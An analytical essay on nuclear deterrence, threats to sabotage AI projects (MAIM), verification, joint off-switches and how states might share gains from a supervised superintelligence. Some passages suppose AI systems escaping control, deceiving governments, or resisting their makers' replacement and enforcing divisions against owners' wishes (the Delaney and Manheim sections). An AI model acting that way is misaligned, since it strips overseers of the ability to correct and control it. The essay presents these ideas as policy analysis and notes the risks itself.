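The Cold War is the longest record of two rivals that could ruin each other. By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union each expected to be able to devastate the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. They never fought each other directly before the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Goldstein and Salib argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that nuclear deterrence was central to avoiding total war.

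Even a 2% risk of war each year would have left a 56% chance of getting through the 29 years from the Cuban missile crisis to 1991, so the peace doesn't prove that war was very unlikely. The rivalry also stayed intense. In Statecraft Lab's *Statecraft Series* (2021), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press discuss why the superpowers kept racing against each other despite having nuclear weapons.

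Nuclear weapons did not preserve the Soviet Union's economic position relative to the United States. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Soviet output rose from about 35% of American output in 1950 to 43% in 1973, then fell to 34% in 1990. Between 1973 and 1990, the Soviet nuclear stockpile roughly doubled, from about 16,000 warheads to more than 30,000, while the American one shrank from about 28,000 to about 21,000. Estimates of Soviet output are uncertain, and the CIA's estimates at the time were higher.

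Russia took over the Soviet arsenal, but its economy was smaller than the Soviet one and shrank through most of the 1990s. By 1998 its output was about 9% of America's on Maddison's figures. Russia still had well over 10,000 warheads, and nobody invaded it. It had kept its independence but lost most of the Soviet Union's economic weight.

The Soviet Union collapsed largely for internal reasons. Growth had been slowing for decades under central planning, and oil prices fell sharply in 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms loosened the Communist Party's control, independence movements grew in the republics, and a failed coup in August 1991 destroyed the central government's remaining authority. Competition with the United States added to the strain. The CIA estimated Soviet military spending in the 1980s at around 15% of output or more, compared with about 6% in the United States.

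China's experience shows that nuclear deterrence doesn't make a state decline either. With at most a few hundred warheads, China more than doubled its share of world output between 1973 and 1998. Mutual vulnerability may therefore protect states from conquest but leave their shares of world output to depend on their economic performance. Mutual vulnerability also didn't stop the Soviet Union from breaking up, and sabotaging American AI projects would not protect a government from that danger today.

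### Retaliation and pre-emption

Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation, whereas MAIM rests on pre-emption.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. They find that MAIM lacks four of these (a clear red line, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding) and consider the other three uncertain. The last column below covers whether each condition still matters if the aim is to stop a project rather than to retaliate.

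| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | AI | Needed for pre-emption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | Progress is gradual | Yes, though it could be approximate |
| Visibility | States can see missiles coming | States may hide projects or misjudge their power | Yes, and earlier |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI attacks could imitate another state's methods | Much less |
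| Ability to retaliate survives | Enough weapons outlast a first strike | Nobody knows what an AI attack could disable | Only to punish |
| The response works | Retaliation almost certainly does terrible damage | Sabotage may fail or only delay a project | Yes |
| Weapons stay under control | Warheads do not launch themselves | An AI may escape control | No, but it gives rivals another reason to act |
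| Mutual understanding | Both sides know what an attack would bring | Governments have not yet accepted MAIM's rules | Yes |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this comparison judges MAIM by the wrong standard, because MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. They add that nuclear deterrence has succeeded even when its assumptions, such as secure second strikes, did not fully hold.

The reply shows that attribution and surviving retaliatory forces are not required, at least for stopping a project. But the two sides are partly addressing different questions about attribution. Wildeford and Delaney ask how a victim would identify the state behind an AI-enabled attack, while Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a saboteur can remain anonymous. The reply does not solve the other practical problems. A government planning pre-emption still has to know what its rival is building, judge when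 to act and have an attack that works.

In a nuclear standoff, uncertainty usually favours restraint, because a state tempted to strike first must be almost sure of destroying its rival's weapons. Under MAIM, the state trying to preserve the balance has to attack, and it has to do so while the danger is still only predicted. Uncertainty about whether its attack would work therefore weakens its threat.

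Mazarr objects more broadly that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of Cold War deterrence. He argues that peace came from each side's inability to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would depend on readiness to strike first. He acknowledges that both superpowers developed weapons and plans for fighting a nuclear war, but he thinks their senior leaders recognised that a large nuclear attack would be futile. He wants states to preserve many ways of retaliating, so that no government could expect to use superintelligence against them and escape punishment.

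Critics and defenders also disagree about who the aggressor would be. Rehman and colleagues call threats to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the aggression and that sabotage is self-defence. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments currently treat AI training as normal business and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

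The leading state's secure nuclear second strike creates a further difficulty for MAIM, because it can discourage sabotage of that state's AI projects as well as conquest. Wildeford and Delaney warn that the American threat to answer a very damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons could also apply to an attack on an AI project. They suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

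Mazarr's alternative depends on trailing states still being able to retaliate after a rival develops advanced AI. If they can't, they may need sabotage to keep their independence.

### How accurate weapons threaten silos

Hendrycks and colleagues list several "superweapons" that might end nuclear deterrence, and allow for others that nobody has thought of yet. Better sensors could expose submarines or pinpoint every mobile missile launcher. A missile defence could stop any missiles that survived a first strike. An AI could deceive a government so elaborately that the government no longer knew what was happening.

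Some of the danger predates advanced AI. Lieber and Press argue in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that more accurate weapons and better sensors are eroding the two main protections for nuclear weapons, hardened shelters and concealment. A single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017.

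Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, reports that two warheads from American land-based missiles aimed at the same Russian silo had a 79% chance of destroying it in 1985 and have about a 96% chance today. Attackers used to avoid sending more than two because one explosion could destroy the next warhead before it arrived. Greater accuracy has reduced that problem, so they can now send three. If the warheads succeed or fail independently, three would have a 99.2% chance of destroying the silo.

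| Attack on 200 silos | Silos expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| Two warheads each, 1985 accuracy | 42 | almost zero |
| Two warheads each, recent accuracy | 8 | 0.03% |
| Three warheads each, recent accuracy | 1.6 | 20% |

Missile silos used to be fairly safe but are now vulnerable. Even in the last row, though, the attacker has only a one-in-five chance of destroying every silo, and the defender might launch its missiles before the warheads land. The attacker must also deal with submarines, mobile missiles and bombers.

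Experts disagree about how complete a disarming strike must be. Many academics think even a few surviving weapons would deter an attack. US policy has long put more value on limiting the damage, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. An attack that destroyed 90% of an arsenal would leave 100 warheads out of 1,000, but only 10 out of 100. Lieber and Press therefore expect the gap between strong and weak nuclear states to widen.

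### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence, although it could start an arms race. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, they explain that a state has three ways to defeat a second strike: destroy all of its rival's weapons first, cut the communications needed to order a launch, or shoot down the missiles that survive.

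Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar works poorly underwater, modern submarines are very quiet, and missile submarines can hide in a huge area of ocean. A rival could use AI to combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but it would have to locate every submarine at about the same time. If five were at sea and an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each, it would have only a 77% chance of destroying them all. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

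This calculation assumes that the attacker's chances against each submarine are independent. If one breakthrough exposed every submarine, the defender would gain little from having more of them.

Recent technical studies suggest that such a breakthrough is unlikely. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, finds that AI analysis of passive sonar is the only technology in the debate that can improve detection. The improvement is gradual, and Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because states can use the same sensors and underwater drones to protect submarines near their own coasts.

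ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020) reached the opposite conclusion, that missile submarines would probably lose their advantages within 30 years. The later studies are more persuasive because they examine particular technologies and the obstacles and countermeasures an attacker would face. But their forecasts extrapolate from today's technologies, and superintelligence might invent others.

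The risk also differs between states. American missile submarines can hide in the Atlantic and Pacific. Chinese and Russian submarines are easier to detect and operate close to home, in waters their navies must defend. During parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, according to Lieber and Press. The lagging state is therefore more likely than the leading state to lose this protection.

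China and Russia also carry missiles on large trucks. AI can search satellite images for them much faster than people can. It can also narrow down where a launcher might be, which can greatly reduce the number of warheads an attacker needs. But hiding a truck takes little technology. MacDonald argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that simple changes in how a state operates its launchers can keep them safe today, and that further countermeasures could protect them in the near future. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention netting over roads, decoys and faster driving. A state well behind in AI could use all of these.

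### Communications and missile defence

Cyberattacks on the systems that transmit launch orders are the greatest uncertainty. The United States has more than 150 such systems, and nuclear states build in many backups. An attacker cannot test its malware on the real network, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a war. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order a launch if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

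A missile defence that could stop a large arsenal has so far been too expensive to build. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks AI could change this by the mid-2030s. Automated engineering could cut the leading state's military costs about tenfold, letting it build dense networks of radar satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

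In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. The advantage would reverse if the interceptor cost $100,000, but that would take a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction that Pimpale forecasts would only make the two cost the same, and the attacker could still add cheap decoys.

A large economic lead could have much the same effect. If one state has ten times its rival's output, it can pay for a $10 million interceptor as easily as its rival pays for a $1 million missile. Unequal growth over several decades could therefore weaken a trailing state's second strike even without a sudden leap in AI. Cheap decoys, hypersonic missiles and nuclear torpedoes would still help the trailing state, but a shrinking share of world output can eventually threaten its survival.

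### Whether defenders have time to adapt

Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, explain that the same technologies can expose nuclear forces or protect them. Which effect comes first depends partly on how fast each side can use the technologies. Winter-Levy describes this as a race between AI progress and the threatened states' efforts to adapt. If AI progresses faster than those states adapt, a disarming strike could temporarily become possible.

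Some nuclear forces take a long time to replace. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which the United States began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. If a rival's military research ran at ten times today's pace, the rival would complete 110 years' worth of research in those 11 years. Decoys and netting take much less time, so a threatened state would probably turn to them first.

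A trailing state might not know that it needed to adapt. New satellites and interceptors are visible, but a rival that used better AI to analyse data it already had would leave few outward signs. The leading state would also be unsure that a strike would work, since it could not rehearse one on every enemy submarine, launcher and silo. Lalwani doubts that a president would risk the country by relying on an AI's conclusion that it had found all of China's nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when it had a nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s.

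The trailing state's second-strike capability could therefore survive mainly because its rival was unsure of defeating it. That would preserve the trailing state's independence, but it could not be sure its weapons were safe either. It might build more warheads, let junior officers launch them, or plan to fire at the first warning of an attack. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Each of these measures makes retaliation more certain and an accidental war more likely.

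### Dominance below the nuclear level

A state can dominate its nuclear rivals in most respects without being able to disarm them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "subnuclear dominance" and distinguish it from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the dominant state's mercy. Their examples of subnuclear superweapons include advanced drones, electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics, and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure.

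Nuclear weapons protect a state's most important interests better than its lesser ones. Suppose a government rates the harm from a nuclear war at 1,000 and the value of its own survival at 500. It would then accept up to a 50% risk of nuclear war to avoid being overthrown. For a disputed island worth 20, it would accept at most a 2% risk, and for better terms of trade worth 2, at most 0.2%. Its rival can therefore press it hard on trade with little danger, somewhat less hard over the island, and hardly at all over its survival.

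Winter-Levy makes the same point with real countries. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Yet the United States has limited power to coerce Russia or North Korea on matters they care about deeply. In such disputes, the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war has an advantage that its rival cannot gain through wealth alone.

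North Korea also shows that a state can keep its government and territory through nuclear deterrence and still have almost no share of the world economy. A trailing nuclear state could end up in a milder version of the same position. Its rival might come to dominate trade, space, the seas and other countries' politics through a series of small gains, without ever threatening anything worth a nuclear war.

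Some of the weapons that Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear would be harder to use this way. A cyberattack that destroyed a country's power, water and hospitals would threaten its survival, and a nuclear-armed victim might retaliate with nuclear weapons. Subnuclear dominance is therefore more likely to consist of steady pressure than of one devastating attack.

### Four possible positions for a trailing nuclear state

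A trailing state could be protected by a second strike that survives the AI its rival is trying to build, or by sabotage that stops that AI. Suppose either protection would preserve the state's independence, but only sabotage would preserve its share of power. Suppose also that sabotage has a 50% chance of working, whether or not the second strike would survive. If the second strike has a 90% chance of surviving, adding sabotage raises the state's chance of keeping its independence from 90% to 95%. If the second strike has only a 30% chance, adding sabotage raises the state's chance from 30% to 65%. In both cases, sabotage raises the chance of keeping its share of power from zero to 50%.

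A government that could still retaliate after a nuclear first strike would therefore threaten sabotage mainly to protect its relative power, not its survival, and its rival might doubt that it would risk a war for that. The threat is more believable when a state is losing its ability to retaliate, but the situation is also more dangerous, because the trailing state has no other protection. That state would also have to act early, because stopping a new AI project would not make its weapons safe again if ordinary improvements in sensors and accuracy had already exposed them.

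| | Sabotage works | Sabotage fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Second strike survives** | Trailing nuclear states keep their independence and can keep their shares, unless unequal growth erodes them. | They keep their independence and can resist demands that threaten it. Their shares and their influence over other matters shrink. |
| **Second strike fails** | They keep their independence and perhaps their shares, but only while sabotage continues to work. | They keep only what the dominant state allows them. |

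## How a standoff could become an agreed division

A trailing state that relies on the threat of sabotage to keep its share of power will eventually need another way to protect it, because the threat will probably weaken as AI projects become smaller and more secure. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch one at the end of their paper. In their scenario, AI first makes states richer, so their leaders see more to gain from trade than from confrontation, and tensions ease. A "slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion" then produces a superintelligence, with "negotiated benefit-sharing" among the states.

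Along the way, states would replace the tools that each uses alone with tools they use together.

| | One state acts alone | States act together |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about a project | Espionage | Verification |
| Stopping a project | Sabotage | Joint off-switches |

Fear of sabotage is supposed to move states from a standoff to an agreed division, because a state that lets rivals see its project gives them less reason to attack it. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks placed the last step far in the future. He expected rivals to block superintelligence until it came with "clear benefit sharing or something more multilateral".

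The paper does not specify how large each state's share would be or which states would supervise the recursion. It also does not explain what would make the strongest state keep sharing once superintelligence existed.

### Détente and AI in 2026

Relations between Washington and Beijing improved in 2026. President Trump visited China in May, and the two countries agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for AI cooperation as promising. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* is more cautious, describing the boards that came out of the summit as "a management device" rather than a settlement. The Board of Trade seems to cover only non-sensitive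 goods, which leaves out AI, advanced chips and Taiwan.

The governments took up AI separately. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described plans for the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue covers more than vastly superhuman AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

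Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

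None of these reported agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, so a state could honour all of them and still begin a recursion. The incident channel is probably the most useful of them in a sabotage standoff, because a government that had just lost a training run could question its rival before retaliating, though it would have no way to check the answer.

The events of 2026 also give little support to the idea that better trade relations will lead to a détente over AI. The American and Chinese governments eased tension over ordinary goods but kept competing over chips. The American rule against Chinese use of overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, the day before Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement.

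Private companies do much to determine how fast AI advances, and their leaders have long seen the appeal of a recursion, in which AI systems help to make smarter ones. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on how this could turn a temporary lead into "a durable advantage", and OpenAI's Sam Altman on doing a decade of research in a year or a month. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that most frontier companies are planning for a recursion.

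By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were also publishing work on control. OpenAI's decision to cut off internet access during training restricts its own models but doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Kaplan's December article for Anthropic was about measuring capabilities "for pacing the frontier", as its title says, which prepares for pacing but doesn't set a limit. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said he did not expect companies to halt voluntarily. He hoped states would compete over robotics, chips and drones instead of superintelligence.

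### Getting the first inspection

Abecassis objects that a state cannot use a threat to win inspections if it needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI's essay considers a way around this problem: the state could threaten things it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival allows inspections. Abecassis says this seems unprecedented and expects states to resist such blackmail. Anyone who gained access this way would also have to examine the information very carefully.

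Hendrycks and Khoja describe a gentler process, with deterrence as "an organic pathway toward cooperation". The danger of sabotage gives governments a strong reason to build verification systems, which they rarely rush to do otherwise. They would also rather be able to see and stop each other's projects than run an all-out race. Without that ability, a wary government would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt.

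The seriousness of the circle depends on where the red line is drawn. A state can notice a rival's new gigawatt data centre without inspectors, so it can credibly threaten the site and offer restraint in return for a limited inspection. What it learns may then allow a more precise red line. The process could not start with a ban on recursion, because a recursion may look like ordinary computing from outside.

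The Cold War followed roughly this order. The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers that satellites could count, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. If AI verification took fifteen years to make the same progress, the threat of sabotage might fade first.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

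A state that intends to comply may still refuse inspections because of what else they would reveal. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) treats this as the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must be likely enough to expose cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build more weapons of its own, than keep the agreement. In some cases no level of openness meets both requirements.

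A simplified version of their model shows how this happens. Each month, a state that cheats has a probability λ of succeeding, which is worth *G* to it. If it fails, its rival detects the attempt with probability τ. Either success or detection ends the agreement and costs the cheating state a reward of *S*. If cheating is otherwise free, the state complies when

λ(*G* − *S*) ≤ (1 − λ)τ*S*.

Let *G* be 50 and *S* be 10. Suppose that spying alone detects cheating 10% of the time, that the agreement is worth 50 to the inspecting state, and that an attack based only on spying is worth 40. Inspections can raise the detection rate, but each increase of ten percentage points also gives the inspecting state military information that raises the value of an attack by 2. Above a detection rate of 60%, the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the agreement.

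| Monthly chance that cheating succeeds | Detection rate needed | Can an agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | Yes, with spying alone |
| 5% | 21% | Yes, with inspections |
| 10% | 44% | Yes, with inspections |
| 15% | 71% | No |

Faster AI research moves the states to a lower row of the table, because a cheating state can finish its work before anyone notices. Inspections that reveal less military information can make up for this. If they revealed half as much, an agreement could hold even in the last row.

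Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in three arms races that account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspectors therefore could not reassure other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers limited the construction of large warships, which spies could check. Broader limits would have required inspections, which Britain resisted for fear of revealing its military weaknesses.

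Inspections have to be more intrusive when the banned activity is small, quick or easy to mistake for civilian work, and they are riskier when it takes place near other secrets. Coe and Vaynman illustrate this with two possible nuclear bans. Producing the material for a bomb is slow and requires a few large plants, whereas turning the material into a weapon is quick and could happen at many military bases. Chip factories and giant data centres are more like the plants, but a recursion is more like turning the material into a weapon, and it would run alongside a company's trade secrets and perhaps a government's military models.

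Inspections can also be riskier for one country than for another. They reveal little new about sites that private companies own and a free press already covers, so China may have more to lose from them than the United States.

MAIM's advocates want AI projects to stay open to attack, so they may not mind if inspectors learn how to disable one. Both states could accept that if each learned about as much as the other. But if inspectors could also find weaknesses in a country's armed forces or its government's hold on power, the host would have the same reason to refuse as Iraq did.

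Political change may create openings for agreement that technology does not. Vaynman's 2026 book argues that the uncertainty around a new leader or social unrest can make arms control between enemies possible, according to New Books Network's summary, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

### Using AI to inspect AI

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inside the data centre could do the inspecting, examining code and commands and reporting only whether the project complied. A monthly yes-or-no answer carries at most 12 bits of information a year, far less than a human inspector would pick up by accident.

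Both states would have to trust this AI. The host would want proof that the AI was not a spy, and the other state that the host had not tampered with it or fed it false data. They would also have to agree on what it should look for. Hendrycks and Khoja defend somewhat ambiguous red lines, but a government that benefits from ambiguity might not let a machine decide whether its project is "destabilizing".

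In 2025, Hendrycks and his co-authors called such verifiers speculative but increasingly plausible. Hendrycks and Khoja later described research on verification as "early yet promising". In late 2026, outsiders could find the largest data centres but struggled to judge what happened inside them. By Kaplan's figures, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would not have restricted most of the Claude models released that year.

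A treaty that limited training would therefore need access to company records, which none of the reported US–China agreements provides. Checking the location of chips reveals less than checking what they compute, so it is probably the easier place to start.

### Who holds the off-switch

A joint off-switch would let states stop a project without malware or missiles, and the owner could restart the chips once the dispute was over. That would make it safer than sabotage but also more tempting to misuse. A government might threaten to switch off a rival's chips to win an argument about tariffs, especially if those chips also served banks and hospitals.

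Much depends on how many states must agree to a shutdown. If the United States and China could each switch off the other's frontier chips without the other's consent, both would keep the blocking power they have under MAIM in a more reliable form. If a shutdown required both states' consent, each could veto a shutdown of its own project.

The switch would also have to keep working for decades. A state with the chips in its own buildings would have plenty of time to look for a way to remove the switch, and advanced AI could help. The switch would therefore still need to be backed by inspections.

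### Supervising the recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues want the accepted risk of losing control of AI to stay close to three in a million, the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. If AI systems developed their successors over 100 supervised generations, each generation could carry a risk of only about three in a hundred million. Nobody can currently measure a risk that small in an AI system, so the supervising states would have to rely on judgement. A state that expected a small share of the benefits would have less reason to accept any given risk.

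The supervisors would also be very close to a breakout, because a state that copied the system could use it to advance alone. Tan found that an equal split removes the advantage of going first. Agreeing to such a split would help here, but only if the winner honoured it.

In a table of policy options, the paper likens its approach to the international agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites. It contrasts this with the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed an international authority to control the most dangerous nuclear work. But a jointly supervised recursion is more like the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected that plan partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. China could make the same objection if the United States kept its lead in chips while inspections were starting.

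### Dividing the gains

How states divided the gains could matter more than everything they owned beforehand. If the leading state produces 60 units, the trailing state produces 40, and a joint superintelligence adds 900, the gains are nine times the two states' combined output.

| How the states divide the extra 900 | Trailing state's share of the total |
|---|---|
| By population, if the trailing state has 80% of the people | 76% |
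| Equally | 49% |
| By present output | 40% |
| One-tenth to the trailing state | 13% |

China has about 80% of the combined population of China and the United States, so it would have reason to argue for the first rule. The United States would presumably prefer one of the last two. Even the last rule makes the trailing state more than three times richer, and a government whose threat of sabotage is weak might accept it. A trailing state that wants better terms has to negotiate while it can still stop the project.

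### Promises that outlast the threat

Once one state has a decisive advantage, ordinary international pressure can no longer force it to keep sharing. Delaney tentatively suggests building the promise to share into the AI. The United States could add a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments to its model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave. The AI would also have to block any attempt to create a new AI without this rule. Delaney suspects the United States would be reluctant to bind itself so tightly.

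China would also need to confirm that the real system followed the published rule and that no secret system had been built without it. The rule creates a safety problem too, because an AI that stops its makers from replacing it is harder to correct if something else goes wrong. A ban on overthrowing governments would protect survival stability, but it wouldn't preserve any state's share of wealth or computing power. To do that, the AI would have to enforce a division against its owner's wishes.

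Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a looser arrangement in which governments and companies would publicly agree that anyone who gains from breaking an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. A future superintelligence would probably learn of this from its training data. If it shared human ideas of fairness, it might refuse to reward developers who had broken an agreement to build it, and they would have to consider that risk before they started.

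The weak point is an AI that simply obeys its makers. Manheim considers such a system untrustworthy and self-defeating, but a government determined to dominate might want exactly that obedience. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives at least slightly, which seems fair.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a government can later withhold the wealth it shares with its citizens, and suggest also giving each person a key to a portion of computing power that only that person can activate or lease. States could apply the same idea to a joint system by spreading its hardware across several countries, so that no country could run it alone.

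Better algorithms would undermine this arrangement. Suppose the joint system needs all of the shared hardware and the leading state hosts 60% of it. If the computing power needed to run the system fell sixfold a year, the leading state could run a copy alone after about three and a half months. The arrangement would last longer if the joint system kept growing to use all the hardware, because a copy running on 60% of it would be weaker than the original.

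### Three other ways to end the standoff

Abecassis prefers the earlier red line, at advanced chips or data centres, which would stop states from getting close to a recursion. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning supports this choice, because large, slow and visible activities need the least intrusive inspections. The resulting division of power would depend on the terms. A freeze on existing stocks of chips would preserve the leading state's advantage, while an equal cap would let its rival catch up. Abecassis also suggests more research on offering rivals a credible share of the benefits as well as threatening them.

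A multi-sovereign version of MAIM would change the division of power much more. An international body would gather most frontier computing power into a few monitored sites and develop AI there. The model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the heavy industries of recent enemies under a common authority in the 1950s. The body could restrict AI access for members that broke the rules. Members could also switch off computing power themselves if perhaps 30% of them agreed, and the strongest members could still attack a site as a last resort.

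In a group of ten, any three members could stop a dangerous project, so a leading state would need seven allies to protect such a project. Members would share the AI's inventions, and quotas for computing power would take account of population and need. Smaller countries would therefore gain much more than the blocking power they have under MAIM. The leading state would give up the most and has the least reason to join unless it fears sabotage or loss of control. If a member seized the hardware on its territory and disabled the switches, the others would have to threaten missile strikes again.

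Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, combines promises not to attack with hardened and dispersed AI projects. The United States and China would also cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and show restraint in using new AI capabilities. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone.

| Route | What holds states back | Division it would probably leave |
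|---|---|---|
| Supervised recursion (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Inspections and joint off-switches | Whatever shares the states negotiate, if the strongest keeps to them |
| Earlier red lines (MIRI) | Limits on chips and data centres | Close to today's, or more equal under a common cap |
| Multi-sovereign control | An international body, with off-switches held by members | Broad, with shares for smaller countries |
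| Resilient Equilibrium (Mazarr) | Promises, hardening and retaliation | Independent states, with shares set by competition |

Mazarr's route requires the least of governments and would suit gradual AI progress, but it is also the hardest to reverse. Once a leading state has hidden and dispersed its projects, rivals can no longer find them easily enough to inspect them or threaten them credibly. If progress then turned out to be sudden, the trailing states would have given up the leverage they needed to negotiate any of the other three routes.
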